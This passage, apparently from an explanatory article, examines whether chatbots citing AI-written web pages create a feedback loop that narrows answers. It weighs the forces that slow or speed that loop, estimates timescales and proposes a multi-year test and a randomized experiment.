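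Links and reputation should also slow the effects where a search engine gives them enough weight. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score that rises when many well-linked sites link to a site. The AI share was 11.6% on the best-linked sites, 27.5% on the least-linked ones, and about 6% on US government and university domains. But a low AI share on prominent sites helps only if search engines rank those sites higher. In He and Govindan's test with how-to questions, mostly AI-written sites had a median rank of 12 on Bing, compared with 11 for other sites, and 44% of the questions had at least one such site in the top ten. Reputation can also make an AI-written error more visible if a trusted site publishes it, because the error gets the site's high ranking.

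Spam removal probably slows the loop a little. In a July 2026 Ahrefs study reported by Search Engine Journal, 49% of the pages with the least AI text were in Google's index, compared with 40% of those with the most. Google may have removed the missing pages for reasons other than their AI text, and the nine-point gap still leaves plenty of AI text in the index. Spam filters are also unlikely to reject articles like those Druck and Smith added, which are relevant and well organised and answer the question.

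Websites also disappear or change hands, which makes the web more like a replacement design and so speeds up the loop. About two thirds of the mostly AI-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had existed before 2023, and a third of those had been unused or dormant. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic posts about the weather and tattoos.

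User feedback should slow the spread of false claims that people can recognise. In January 2026 Google withdrew some AI Overviews about liver health after The Guardian reported that they were inaccurate, according to Gizmodo's *Google's spam policies now apply to attempts to manipulate AI*. Feedback is less useful against narrowing, because a person who sees one plausible list doesn't know which names are missing. It could make narrowing worse if users rate answers that sound like a consensus more highly and companies train their models on those ratings.

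New events can break up a settled answer because people write pages that contradict it. But few good pages exist in the first hours after an event or a rumour of one, and Ray's imaginary Google update spread in such a gap. Events should therefore slow convergence on old answers but give new errors a better chance to spread.

GPT-5.2 Chat may have cited its own articles so often because it favors its own writing, or because it favors any neat summary. Having many competing models should slow collapse only if it favors its own writing. In that case, each new version of a model should slow collapse too, because it may not favor pages written by the old version.

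The simulations also leave out the profit motive, which probably speeds up the loop. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind about 80% of mostly AI-written sites in Common Crawl, compared with 60% of other sites. One advertising account was linked to 18 such sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs, with more than 290,000 posts in total. A publisher like this writes for whatever questions bring in visitors, so its pages compete to answer the same questions that people ask chatbots.

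Most of the forces that slow the loop are strongest on popular subjects, where many people publish, link and complain. The simulations therefore probably predict the open web best on subjects that get little attention, such as local businesses, minor products and obscure history.

### From a mechanism to a date

A simulation can correctly show how something happens but be useless for predicting when. In these simulations, models repeat what they read, and their answers become new material to read. The live tests confirm that commercial systems repeat what they read, and Ray's case comes close to confirming both steps. It is less certain that models give extra weight to their own articles, because the evidence comes only from simulations.

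The simulations predict that AI text will displace human text as a source and that answers will become more alike. Measurements mostly support the first prediction, since the AI share is rising across the web and among the pages that ChatGPT cites for Druck and Smith's questions. The evidence for the second is mixed, since new websites seem to be becoming less varied while most newer models make a wider range of claims. None of these trends shows that the loop is the cause.

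The simulations don't show how quickly collapse would happen on the open web, because a round has no fixed length in days. Suppose collapse on some question takes *R* rounds, each adding one article made from the model's own answer, and λ such articles appear on the web each year. Collapse would then take about *R*/λ years. With *R* = 20, that is about five months if one article appears every week and twenty years if one appears every year. λ could be high for a question about the best running shoes and zero for one about the name of a lighthouse keeper. The estimate assumes that the chatbot finds the articles and that nothing else changes, so the forces above would alter *R* as well.

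Predicting a date would require a forecast of λ, and researchers don't yet agree on how quickly AI text in general is spreading. Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles has been close to 50% for five quarters. If half of all new pages were AI-written and old ones gradually disappeared, the AI-written share of the whole web would approach 50% ever more slowly. Visokay and colleagues found instead that growth in this share has sped up. Both could be right, because Graphite counts only English articles and lists, while Visokay and colleagues also count other kinds of page and human text edited with AI. But extending the two trends to 2030 would give very different forecasts of the web.

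### A test that could refute the simulations

A good test would follow the same questions for several years and separate changes in the pages from changes in the models.

1. Choose 600 questions in advance, including "best of" questions, requests for advice and facts that change. Include both popular and obscure subjects.
2. Every month for three years, put each question to several commercial chatbots ten times. Save the answers, the cited pages and the top 50 search results.
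3. Have an open-weight model, whose weights stay the same throughout, answer from each month's saved pages. A lasting trend in its answers must come from the pages.
4. Have each new commercial model answer from the first month's pages. A trend in these answers must come from the models.
5. For each question, count the retrieved pages that closely match an answer a chatbot gave in an earlier month.

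The simulations predict that the fixed model's answers will become more alike on questions where more of these matching pages appear. If the matching pages increase for three years and the answers stay as varied as before, the predicted direction is wrong for the web. If the matching pages never become common, the loop is too weak to matter for those questions, whatever effect a stronger loop would have.

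A positive result would be harder to interpret, because pages and answers can also grow more alike when people reach a real consensus. The researchers would therefore also need an experiment. They could take another 600 questions on obscure, harmless subjects and pick half at random. For each of these, they would publish one article a month for a year on ordinary websites, based on a chatbot's own answer and checked for accuracy by a person. The other half would get no articles. A third group, with articles by another company's model, would test whether it matters which model wrote them.

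If the change in the same-answer rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, which is only a guess, the difference between two groups of 300 would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The experiment could then usually detect an effect of seven points, about a tenth of the 67-point rise in one of Druck and Smith's large Search experiments. If the chatbots retrieved the articles and the answers still didn't become more alike, answer collapse would have failed to carry over to real search under those conditions. If the chatbots never retrieved them, the search system would have broken the loop before the model's preferences could have any effect.
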